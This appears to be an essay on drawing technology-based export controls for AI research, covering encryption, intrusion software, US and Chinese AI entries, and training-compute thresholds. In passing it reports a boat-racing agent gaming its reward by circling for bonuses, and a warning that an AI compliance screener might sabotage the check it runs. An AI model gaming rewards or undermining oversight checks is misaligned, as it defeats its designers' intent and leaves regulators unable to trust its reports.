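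Premise 4 covers every technical condition that anyone might write, so a single good condition would refute it. Failed conditions can't prove it, however many there are, but they are still instructive. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then built a missile that entered an orbital path but came down on its target before completing a circle. The LawAI article explains that an object is in orbit only once it has gone all the way round, so the missile was legal. In 1979 the Soviets agreed to a ban that covered it.

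Some techniques are easier to replace than others. In the radar study described earlier, a network pretrained on ordinary photographs beat one made for radar images, so a control on the radar network would have achieved little. Aitel notes that the code covered by the January 2020 rule could also process medical images or images from 3-D games, uses the rule would not cover. But some techniques made for one military sensor may have no general substitute, and a narrow control on one of them would not be trivial.

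### A second review

Officials review each licence application before they refuse it, so a false alarm leads to a delay and some paperwork rather than a lost publication.

Suppose reviewers in the invented example read all 8,015 papers caught by the neural-network line, keep 80 percent of the sensitive ones restricted, and clear 95 percent of the harmless ones. Then 76 sensitive papers and 396 harmless ones remain restricted, and precision rises from 1.2 to 16 percent. The review's r/f is 80 divided by 5, or 16, so it multiplies the odds that a restricted paper is sensitive by 16. If reviewers started from the middle line instead, they would read only 278 papers and leave 64 sensitive papers and about 10 harmless ones restricted.

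*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists two procedures of this sort among 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on certain research. In one, inspectors review papers before publication. In the other, an AI system screens a laboratory's code and experiment logs and reports only findings relevant to compliance, which would make it feasible to check thousands of projects. Scher warns that developers might trick the screening system, and that the system might try to sabotage the check.

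A second review makes a broad line workable, but it requires giving up premise 2. If the method doesn't separate sensitive from harmless work, reviewers must decide whether to clear a paper based on the work's use or power. The technology-based line then determines only who has to submit to review. The review also can't catch sensitive papers that fall outside that line.

### The value of delay

A narrow line may still be worth having if a rival needs time to get round it. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that if AI begins to improve very rapidly, a lead of only months could be decisive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects this and similar statements. On this view, a control that only forces a rival to rediscover a training method could prevent a great deal of harm.

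The delay may be short, however. Scher cites Barnett's finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, were developed with less computing power than eight H100s, a common AI chip, provide. Scher knows of no way to detect all computer clusters of that size. A rival with a few good researchers could repeat many such experiments unnoticed. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail at large scale, and testing them at that scale takes far more chips. If someone has already published a substitute, the delay is close to zero.

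Delay can also backfire. Flynn describes how American export controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer. The builders used Chinese processors instead, and less than a year and a half later the machine was the fastest in the world. The Chinese chip industry gained experience, along with hundreds of millions of dollars that would otherwise have gone to Intel. Restricting research also postpones both the benefits and the risks of AI. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) acknowledges this but considers some loss of speed worth accepting for safer development.

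### Proxies that drift from their purpose

So far r and f have been fixed, but in practice they can change while the text of the rule stays the same. The LawAI article calls the result governance misspecification, which occurs when the term or measure a legal rule uses as a proxy for its purpose fails to serve that purpose. The name comes from AI safety research. OpenAI researchers once trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming it would score by finishing the race. Instead, it drove the boat in circles and collected the same bonuses repeatedly.

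Some laws on new technology have failed because they were too narrow, and others because they were too broad. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars. It defined "autonomous vehicle" so broadly that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace the law.

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was too narrow, and it was obsolete in less than six years. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common in homes and required makers of digital recording devices to pay royalties. But the Act's definition of a digital musical recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When an early MP3 player appeared, a court held that the Act did not cover it because it copied its music from a hard drive.

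A control that named an AI technique could become too narrow or too broad as the technology changed. If researchers moved from the transformer to another architecture, a control on transformers would miss more of the dangerous work. If more everyday products used transformers, it would cover more harmless work. The LawAI article predicts that thresholds of computing power will develop both problems at the same time.

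People who know how they are assessed also tend to work towards the measure and neglect its purpose. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, traces this point to an observation the economist Charles Goodhart made in 1975. Regulators can make the same mistake. Gupta and Reddie argue that American officials never specified the harm that AI export controls should prevent, so computing power, at first a proxy for danger, gradually became the thing to control. When officials later relaxed the rules, they had no agreed test of harm to apply, and the debate turned to trade and industrial advantage.

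The LawAI article recommends that lawmakers state a rule's purpose in its text, review regularly whether the rule still serves that purpose, and give agencies the power to update it quickly. A stated purpose helps courts decide unclear cases, but it also leaves more to the judge's discretion, so exporters lose some of the certainty that made a rule attractive. Regular updates can keep a well-drawn line current, but they can't help if no technical feature separates sensitive from harmless work.

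### General capability as the strategic asset

All the calculations above treat sensitive papers as rare. The strongest objection to the argument is that they are not. If the most valuable thing a state can keep from its rivals is highly capable general AI, then a paper on faster training is sensitive because its method works for everything. A broad line would then reflect the breadth of the danger.

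Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) supply the premise for this objection in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and warn that destabilising advances in AI could rupture the balance of power. They compare a nation that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) accepts that such a decisive advantage could replace a world of independent states with a hierarchy, but considers a race for it profoundly dangerous, partly because the United States might lose.

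The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would draw the line around general capability, restricting training improvements that significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose systems or dramatically cut the computing power they need. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general capability. Export controls, by contrast, usually restrict some applications and leave general methods free. *The Closing Window* (2026) also favours restricting research that raises general capability, and expects that governments would need some limits of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months. Both aim to halt dangerous development everywhere, including at home, whereas export controls are meant to preserve one country's lead.

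In the invented example, the objection changes the prior odds. Suppose that 3,000 of the 10,000 papers advance general capability and therefore count as sensitive, and that the neural-network line still catches 8,015 papers, including 95 percent of the sensitive ones. The line then catches 2,850 sensitive papers and 5,165 harmless ones. Precision rises to 36 percent, and the line is better than nothing once h exceeds 1.8, compared with 83 before. But r/f is still only about 1.3, and choosing papers at random would give a precision of 30 percent. So the objection can justify restricting a large part of the field, but it doesn't make "uses neural networks" a good description of that part.

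The main reply is that a country that restricts general methods to protect its lead may slow the research that produces the lead. Brookings' *The tension between AI export control and U.S. AI innovation* (2024) cites a 2021 report on how many students the deemed-export rule could affect. Foreign nationals made up 74 percent of full-time graduate students in electrical engineering and 72 percent in computer and information sciences. Brookings expects that universities would have to cut back their AI research dramatically if the government controlled a wide range of advanced AI. Flynn adds that broad software controls would reduce private investment in research, fall hardest on small companies, and make the country less attractive to foreign researchers.

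These costs matter even more if AI strengthens a country the way electricity did. *Engines of Power* (2021) finds that electricity changed military power through many separate applications, and indirectly by making industry more productive. If AI does the same, a country gains strength by spreading it through the economy, and a broad control would slow that spread. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that AI may advance so continuously that no single step gives decisive superiority, and that a rival able to steal a model's weights could catch up anyway. A government can still want a lead without believing it would be decisive. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the dominant American view as a wish to preserve a general technological advantage over China, which need not include a race to superintelligence.

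Whether a broad line is justified depends largely on how an advantage in AI would arise. If a lead of a few months could produce a sudden advantage, keeping each general advance from a rival might justify wrongly restricting hundreds of papers. If the advantage comes slowly, through adoption across the economy, keeping an advance from a rival is worth much less, and much of the harm from the control falls on the country imposing it. Nobody has yet observed a decisive advantage from AI, so the case for a sudden one rests on forecasts. The evidence for a slow one comes from older technologies that could not do research themselves.

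Even a government convinced by the objection would still have to put the line in writing. The draft treaty relies on the words "significantly" and "dramatically" to draw it, and would set up a Research Controls division to interpret them, answer researchers' questions and revise the categories. The paper on faster training would be restricted research if it dramatically reduced the computing power needed, and the division would have to decide how large a reduction counts as dramatic.

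## Lines drawn by technique: encryption, hacking tools and neural networks

If officials had to decide which savings in computing power count as "dramatic", they could look to earlier attempts to define a technology for control. In the 1990s the United States restricted encryption by describing what the software did. In 2013 a group of 41 countries agreed on a similar control for hacking tools, and the United States and China have since added kinds of AI to their control lists. The wording of these rules and the objections to them are on record, so readers can check whether each rule was too broad or too narrow.

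### Encryption and the length of a key

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Until the end of 1996 the American munitions list covered most software that could keep information secret, and exporters needed a State Department licence. The list exempted software that only confirmed who had sent a message or that nobody had altered it. Because the list classified software by what it did, regardless of who used it, it covered web browsers and e-mail programs as well as military ciphers.

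Officials set a limit on key length so that ordinary encryption products could be exported. From 1992, mass-market software could leave the country after a quick review if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1996 the government raised the limit to 56 bits, which allows 65,536 times as many values, for companies that promised to build in a way for police to recover keys. It dropped that condition in 1998.

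This was the kind of numerical limit Aitel recommends, and any exporter could apply it by counting bits. But it separated strong encryption from weak, and banks want strong encryption as much as foreign armies do. Faster computers also made the limit outdated, as they did the limits on computer speed. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used idle machines to find the 40-bit key of a Netscape browser session in eight days. Three years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a computer that found a 56-bit key in less than three days. The export versions of American products therefore protected foreign customers badly, while a foreign government could write strong encryption itself or buy it elsewhere.

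The line was also hard to enforce against people who gave software away. Phil Zimmermann's free e-mail encryption program, PGP, spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. The federal government investigated him for three years and brought no charges. In 1995 MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, which anyone could lawfully export and scan.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, challenged the line in court. He had written a short program, Snuffle, that turned a hash function into a cipher. A hash function computes a short fingerprint of a file, and people could export one freely because it checked messages rather than hiding them. A few lines of code were therefore enough to cross the technical boundary between unrestricted and restricted software. The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a licence to export Snuffle, which in practice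 meant that he could not publish it online.

He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that the government may not require permission to publish it. A district court agreed, and in May 1999 so did a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco, by two votes to one. The appeals court then withdrew that ruling so a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before they did. A judge dismissed the rest of the case in 2003, and it produced no binding appeal ruling on whether requiring a licence for source code is constitutional.

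Under the new rules of January 2000, companies could export encryption of any key length to private customers in most countries after a single technical review. They could also export retail products to foreign governments. People who published source code openly only had to notify the U.S. government.

Encryption is still on the control list. The main entry covers products that use keys longer than 56 bits to keep data secret, which on its own would include nearly every phone and laptop, but exclusions remove most of them. A comparison by the law firm Akin Gump lists three grounds for exclusion: the product's primary function is something else, it uses cryptography only for a purpose such as authentication, or it is a mass-market product. A licence exception covers most of the remaining products once the exporter or the Bureau of Industry and Security has classified them, though some exports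 require reports. The 56-bit limit now has little effect on which products can be exported, and the control mainly keeps the government informed about what companies sell.

### The 2013 entry on intrusion software

*Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck 2018) traces the control on hacking tools to the Arab Spring, which revealed that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with software from Western companies. In 2013 Britain and France persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement to add "intrusion software" to its control list.

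To meet the definition, software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a computer's protective countermeasures. It must also either extract or change data, or alter a program's normal path so that the program carries out instructions from outside.

The negotiators controlled products specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and technology for developing it. They left intrusion software itself uncontrolled, apparently because security researchers need to exchange samples of it.

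Security researchers objected that even this was far too broad. In *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software ... Put Security Research and Defense At Risk*, Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) argued that the definition confused a technique with one of its uses. Changing a program's normal path is basic to software engineering. Programmers use Microsoft's Detours library to do this when they repair and monitor running software, and BlackICE, an early personal firewall for Windows, installed itself the same way. The definition exempted debuggers and a few other tools, but modern security products combine too many techniques for a short list of exemptions to cover.

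Leaving samples uncontrolled did not help much either, according to Bratus and colleagues. To find flaws, researchers increasingly use programs that automatically generate exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). They need to share these programs, which the entry controlled.

### The American proposal of 2015

American officials then read the entry about as broadly as its wording allowed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed a licence requirement for every destination except Canada. The controlled items included penetration-testing products, which companies use to find weak points in their own networks by attacking them. The bureau also counted proprietary research on vulnerabilities as controlled technology. The usual exception for mass-market software would not apply, and almost the only licence-free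 exports would be those to or for the US government.

The bureau planned to issue broad licences and to look favourably on exports to most foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to business partners in allied countries. It would normally refuse a licence for tools that supported rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, or zero-day exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker, even though defenders study both. The bureau asked companies whether the rule would harm their legitimate research and admitted that it did not know the impact.

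The answers were overwhelmingly hostile. Symantec and FireEye, two large security companies, complained that the definition covered ordinary products that protect computers by modifying running code. Katie Moussouris, then chief policy officer of the security company HackerOne, told SC Media that the rule would act as "a dragnet, sweeping in all the useful tools". Privacy International had campaigned for controls on surveillance exports, yet its *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* found that the proposal lacked clear protection for research.

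The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal. In 2016 American negotiators tried and failed to persuade the other members to narrow the entry. By then, as Moussouris later wrote in The Hill, every other member had put the 2013 wording into its national rules. The same text did not cause the same backlash in those countries, which suggests that the American interpretation was part of the problem. Hinck likewise faults the Commerce Department for widening the scope and offering no exception for research, though he reports that companies also objected to the definition itself.

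### The rewriting of 2017 and the rule of 2021

In December 2017 the members agreed on three main changes. To be covered, software now had to be specially designed for the "command and control" of intrusion software, whereas previously it was enough to operate or communicate with such software. The entry now excluded programs that only deliver updates authorised by a system's owner. It also excluded technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure (reporting a flaw to those who can fix it) or for responding to a cyber incident. The definition of intrusion software stayed the same.

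The United States adopted the revised entry in October 2021. Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* explains that the bureau created a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), to answer the earlier complaints. ACE permits exports to most countries, with limits that depend on the recipient. For private customers in countries such as China and Russia, it covers only a few kinds of export, including vulnerability disclosure, incident response and sales to certain favoured users. It does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without the owner's authorisation, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024).

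Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in hospital software and writes an exploit to prove it. Under the 2015 proposal, the researcher might have needed a licence to send the exploit and an explanation of how it works to the software's maker abroad. The present rule requires no licence for this, because the purpose is disclosure. If the researcher instead sold the identical code and explanation to a private firm that meant to break into hospitals, neither the exemption for disclosure nor ACE would apply.

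The revised rule is still hard to use. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) describes ACE as so dependent on the facts of each case that it helps only with a narrow subset of exports. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) contains at least 34 questions, including one from a penetration tester who sometimes writes software during an exercise and carries it to clients on a laptop.

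### The notice of November 2018

In 2018 Congress required the Commerce Department to control "emerging and foundational technologies" that matter to national security. That November the department asked the public which emerging technologies to control. It offered 14 broad categories as examples, and the one for AI was mostly a list of techniques. The law firm Thompson Hine (2018) lists the first items as neural networks and deep learning (such as brain modelling and classification) and genetic algorithms, which improve a solution by imitating evolution. Digital Watch's *The US government is considering controls on exports of emerging technologies* also mentions reinforcement learning, computer vision and natural language processing. A control based on these headings would have covered most AI work.

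More than 200 companies, universities and interest groups responded, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). ASME's *Department of Commerce's Proposed Export Controls Deemed a Hazard to Innovation* reports that most of them feared such broad rules could hamper innovation. World Politics Review's *The Pitfalls of Trying to Curb Artificial Intelligence Exports* quotes Ed Black, who led a computer industry association and had worked on export controls in government, describing the plan as "potentially very sweeping."

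The Center for Data Innovation (2018), a think tank that favours wide use of data, asked the department to leave AI out altogether. It argued that most uses of AI would be civilian and that foreign firms would take over any market that American companies had to leave. It also denied that these technologies were emerging. Companies had used expert systems, programs that apply rules written by human specialists, since at least the 1980s, and research on natural language processing went back to the 1950s.

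A technique's age alone is a weak objection to controlling it, since gyroscopes are also old and are still on control lists. Age matters because any rival already has access to a technique that has been in textbooks for decades. The comments also come mainly from people whom a control would have burdened, and they criticize a rule that did not yet exist. The notice excluded fundamental research and only asked for advice. The department did not then control neural networks, reinforcement learning or computer vision as such, so the broadest approach never got beyond a list of headings.

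### The geospatial entry of January 2020

Fourteen months later the department controlled one kind of AI software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) covers software specially designed for training a deep convolutional neural network to analyse geospatial imagery and point clouds. Geospatial imagery shows the earth's surface, usually from above, and a point cloud is a set of measured positions that together trace a surface. The software must also meet four conditions:

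1. It has a graphical interface in which the user marks objects, such as vehicles or houses, to collect positive and negative examples.
2. It makes the positive examples more uniform by adjusting their scale, colour and rotation.
3. It trains the network on the positive and negative examples to detect the object.
4. It uses the trained network to find objects by matching their rotational pattern with that of the positive examples.

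A program that met all four criteria needed a licence for export to any country except Canada, unless the export was by or to the US government. Officials decided applications case by case.

A list of joint conditions catches little almost by construction. If condition i holds for a share rᵢ of the sensitive programs, the recall of the whole entry is

r ≤ min(r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄)

because a program has to meet every condition. If only one sensitive program in ten matches rotational patterns, the entry catches at most one in ten, however common the other features are. Aitel considers the fourth condition the only unusual one, since nearly any machine-learning project has an interface, cleans up its data and trains on examples. He adds that several public projects already did what the entry described, or came close. A developer could also leave the entry's scope by replacing the graphical interface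 with typed commands. RT-DETR and the other detectors in the military test described earlier would have escaped anyway, because their makers did not design them specially for geospatial imagery.

The entry may still have done what its drafters wanted. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2020) infers from the detailed wording that officials had reviewed a particular existing product. If so, the entry worked more like the letter to Anthropic than like a rule for a class of software. But even this narrow description could cover unintended products. Braverman and Wong (2020), in *U.S. Adopts Strict Controls for Export of Certain Geo-Spatial Imagery Software Technology*, warned that it might apply to some software for self-driving cars, which also use point clouds.

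The control was temporary from the start. Entries in its series last one year, and the government can extend them twice, by a year each time, while it seeks agreement from other countries. The United States proposed the entry to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but the pandemic prevented a formal meeting of members in 2020, and they had too little time to discuss it in 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) extended the control for the last time, to 6 January 2023. Any further extension would have needed a decision by the department's under secretary, published in the official register.

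No such decision appears in the amendment history of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, as it stood in June 2026. The table still lists the entry, with its expiry date of January 2023, but it also lists an epoxy that hides components from X-rays, with an expiry date in 2016, so a listed entry is not necessarily in force. The geospatial control has therefore almost certainly lapsed. The software would still be subject to the catch-all controls, but its type alone would no longer trigger a licence requirement.

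| | Notice of November 2018 | Entry of January 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | Whole techniques, such as neural networks and computer vision | Software for training one type of network on one type of image, with four further conditions |
| What it would catch | Most AI work | Perhaps a few products |
| How to avoid it | Give up modern AI | Omit one feature, or use a general detector |
| Outcome | No control on these techniques as such | Apparently lapsed in January 2023 |

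The pair fits the argument that every line is too narrow or too broad but can't prove it. The department tried only one narrow entry, and nobody published a count of what it caught. The pandemic, not a finding that the entry had failed, kept the other countries from deciding whether to adopt it.

### CSET's recommendations

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, responded to the 2018 notice. In *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2019), CSET warned of substantial security risks if democratic nations lost their lead in AI. In 2020, a month after the geospatial entry, Flynn set out the centre's advice that the government should put no new export controls on general-purpose AI software, untrained algorithms or data without military use.

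Besides the harm to research, Flynn had two reasons to oppose such controls. The first was that they would not stop the software from spreading. Even companies that sell expensive programs often fail to prevent piracy, and the makers of general-purpose libraries want as many people as possible to copy their code. The code and the communities of programmers who improved it were already online. If the United States withdrew from those communities, the rest of the world would continue the work without it.

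Flynn's second reason was political. The government needed the cooperation of AI companies and researchers, and relations were already poor. Google had withdrawn from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. When an AI laboratory withheld one of its own trained models for fear of misuse, many researchers protested. They were unlikely to accept a legal restriction they considered illogical and ineffective.

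By contrast, Flynn considered software with one specific application, trained algorithms and militarily sensitive data useful targets for controls, but thought the existing lists already covered them. Companies already guard such products because they make money selling them. Flynn even expected controls on tools of surveillance and repression to improve relations with researchers, many of whom opposed such uses.

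These recommendations still fit software libraries well but fit the strongest language models less well. Those models are general-purpose, yet their owners have the commercial motive for secrecy that Flynn saw only in specialised products. A control on the models' weights would therefore be easier to enforce than one on a library, though it would still be over-inclusive.

### China's entries of 2020

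China has also used short descriptions of techniques to control exports. In August 2020, its government revised its catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports for the first time since 2008. The additions included technology for "personalised information push services based on data analysis", meaning recommendation algorithms, and for AI interactive interfaces, including speech recognition. A company needs government approval before starting substantive negotiations to export a restricted technology.

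The timing suggested that the new entry was aimed at TikTok. Earlier that month, President Trump had ordered its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business. A buyer would want the algorithm that chooses each user's next video, because TikTok depends on it, and the new entry meant that Beijing had to approve its transfer. ByteDance promised to comply, and no sale followed that year. When a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese investors took over the American business in January 2026, ByteDance licensed the algorithm to it for retraining on American users' data.

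Manus, a company with Chinese founders that had moved to Singapore, makes AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. The next month, China's Ministry of Commerce said it would examine whether the deal complied with the rules on technology exports, among others. The export catalogue's entry on interfaces includes "interactive understanding", which officials could take to cover an agent that follows instructions in ordinary language. The catalogue helped to bring the deal under review, but Chinese authorities prohibited the purchase in April 2026 under the rules on foreign investment.

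A control on recommendation algorithms is narrower than one on "neural networks", but it still covers far more than sensitive work, because nearly every shopping site and news app recommends things to its users. China could accept this imprecision because it only needed the legal power to hold up one or two known transactions. A licence requirement provided that power and left officials free to approve everyone else. The arrangement leaves companies uncertain about what will be approved, much like Schauer's drivers under an officer told to "ensure safe driving". It also would not stop a rival from learning how recommendation algorithms work, since researchers around the world publish on them.

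### What made the revised rules workable

The rules on encryption and intrusion software both looked hopeless at first, but exporters now live with both. A defender of technique-based controls can fairly argue that giving up on these rules in 1995 or 2015 would have been premature. However, most of the changes that made them tolerable had little to do with technique.

Relief from encryption export controls depended on a product's main function, market and buyer, or, for programmers, on whether they had published their code. For intrusion software, it depends mainly on the purpose of an exchange, the recipient, and what the exporter knows about later use. The 2017 revision made one technical improvement, changing the wording to "command and control", which probably freed some ordinary tools from the controls. American officials decided this wasn't enough and added License Exception ACE.

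Bratus and colleagues, who criticized the "intrusion software" definition, proposed replacing it with "exfiltration software", which secretly sends data out of a computer, since surveillance can hardly work without that step. This is a better technical description because it fits far fewer harmless programs. But many harmless programs do send data out, so the definition also excludes any program whose user or administrator has given informed permission. The same code can have permission on one computer and not on another, so its technical features alone can't determine whether the definition covers it.

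Premise 2 of the argument, that a technology-based control may refer only to features of the method, therefore describes the first versions of these rules better than the versions that lasted. The later versions use the technique to determine who has to check the rule, and use purpose, recipient and market mostly to determine which cases are restricted.

It is also unclear how well the revised rules serve their original aims. The encryption rules became workable largely because the government stopped trying to keep strong encryption from foreigners. The European Union's control list had an entry for intrusion software from 2015, but Hinck notes that revelations of European companies selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators continued. Some of those sales may have been licensed, in which case the fault lay with the officials who approved them, not with how the rule defined the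 technology. In either case, a rule that exporters find workable may still prevent few of the sales it was meant to stop.

Revision was also slow, and the American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the Wassenaar decision of 2013. Intrusion techniques changed in that period, but the basic idea of taking over a running program did not. An entry for an AI training method would have to stay relevant in a field where the leading methods can change within a year or two.

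The exemptions that made the other two rules workable would also be hard to copy for AI research. Like catch-all controls, they depend on knowing the recipient or the purpose, and researchers who publish a paper on faster training usually know neither.

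## Thresholds of computing power and model size

The rules on encryption and intrusion software described what a program does. A government could instead leave all methods uncontrolled and restrict only AI systems above a certain size, using the amount of computing that went into a system as an indirect measure of its capability. A paper on faster training and a program that reads X-rays would both remain uncontrolled, and only the largest models would need a licence.

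### Counting the operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out while training a model, counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. For a language model, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the weights that the model learns, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the network to find how each weight should change takes about four more.

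A model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs

6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, an AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take 10,000 of these chips about a year. They estimate that renting newer chips for a training run of that size would cost roughly $70 million, and for a run of 10^25 operations roughly $7 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments.

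A rule could count parameters instead of training compute, but many large models now use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. If the trillion-parameter model used a twentieth of them, N in the formula would be 50 billion and training would take about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Its parameter count would be the same as if it used them all. A parameter threshold would also miss a small model trained on an enormous amount of text. Training compute reflects both the number of parameters used per token and the amount of training text.

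### Four rules and their numbers

| Rule | Number | What it attached to the number | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10^26 | Developers had to tell the government about training plans, the security of the weights and safety test results | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| US export entry for model weights, 4E091 (January 2025) | 10^26 | Exporters of unpublished weights would have needed a licence | The Commerce Department announced its rescission in May 2025 |
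| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Developers must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights | In force; these duties have applied since August 2025 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) | 10^26 | Developers must publish safety information and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |

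Only the second of these was an export control. It exempted published weights, and also unpublished models less powerful than the best published one, since a rival could download the better model. The rule that created the control also capped chip exports by country, and the new administration said the rule "stifled American innovation", according to the Harvard Law Review. Two days before exporters had to comply, the administration announced that it was dropping the rule, so there is no record of how the control would have worked.

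The other three rules concern safety and do not restrict where a model can be sent. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", meaning harm on a large scale. A company may contest the presumption, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold. California counts the operations used in fine-tuning and other later training as well as the original run, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The 2023 executive order had a second, much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. American limits on investment in foreign AI companies also use training compute, but combine it with intended use.

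### Why regulators like compute

Code and weights are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects, so a government can deny someone chips far more easily than an algorithm. Sastry and colleagues argue that this makes computing power the best point of intervention among the inputs to AI. Large training runs are also hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. In addition, a few companies dominate several steps in making the chips.

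Heim and Koessler add several reasons for basing a rule on training compute. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, because they plan runs that cost tens of millions of dollars. Officials can therefore require good security for the weights during training. A cloud provider can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model or its data. Training compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold mostly spares universities and small firms. Finally, a company that uses less compute to stay below the threshold will, with the same methods, produce a weaker model.

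Compute is not a good measure of danger. Heim and Koessler describe how compute correlates with loss (how badly a model predicts text), loss with capability, and capability with risk. Each correlation is imperfect. In the simplest statistical model, correlations along a chain multiply, so three correlations of 0.9 would leave a correlation of about 0.73 between compute and risk. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

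They conclude that compute should serve only as a first filter. This crude measure should trigger light duties, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model, and the test results should then determine what else the developer must do. Other fields use similar filters. American environmental officials check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before they begin a full risk assessment, and the EU's Digital Services Act applies closer scrutiny to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) similarly defends compute thresholds as an easy but imperfect way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

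In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned whether training compute tracks risk at all and warned that any threshold could soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks the limited role thresholds play in existing law. The reply works for the EU and California, where a company whose model is wrongly flagged has to do some testing and paperwork. It is weaker for an export control, because the company can lose its foreign customers. The model-weights entry relied on the threshold more than Heim and Koessler think is justified, unless officials had tested each model before refusing a licence.

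### How many models are above each line

The research group Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP by about mid-2025. They came from a dozen developers, including the Saudi oil company Aramco and the French start-up Mistral. Only xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10^26, and Epoch AI labelled the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative.

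Clark (2024) predicted in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. He guessed that Mistral's largest model had already passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI later estimated its training compute at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. It is hard to say whether the dozen developers now above the threshold are more than the EU expected, but they include companies other than the few American giants.

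These counts also show how hard it is to apply the threshold from outside. Many developers don't publish their training compute, so Epoch AI often infers it from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 for the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, which would have put the model above the EU's threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. Epoch AI thought another 22 models were below 10^25 but couldn't rule out that they were above it. A regulator can demand the true figure from companies in its own territory, but a government monitoring a foreign rival has to rely on similar estimates.

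Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. If these projections are right, thresholds that once covered one or two models will cover dozens or even hundreds.

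### Capability that the count misses

A compute threshold can also miss models that are more capable than their training compute suggests, partly because developers now use more reinforcement learning after pretraining, the main training run. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining compute. They knew that later improvements could help a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times the compute, but fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to the number of operations, and measuring every fine-tuned version seemed impractical.

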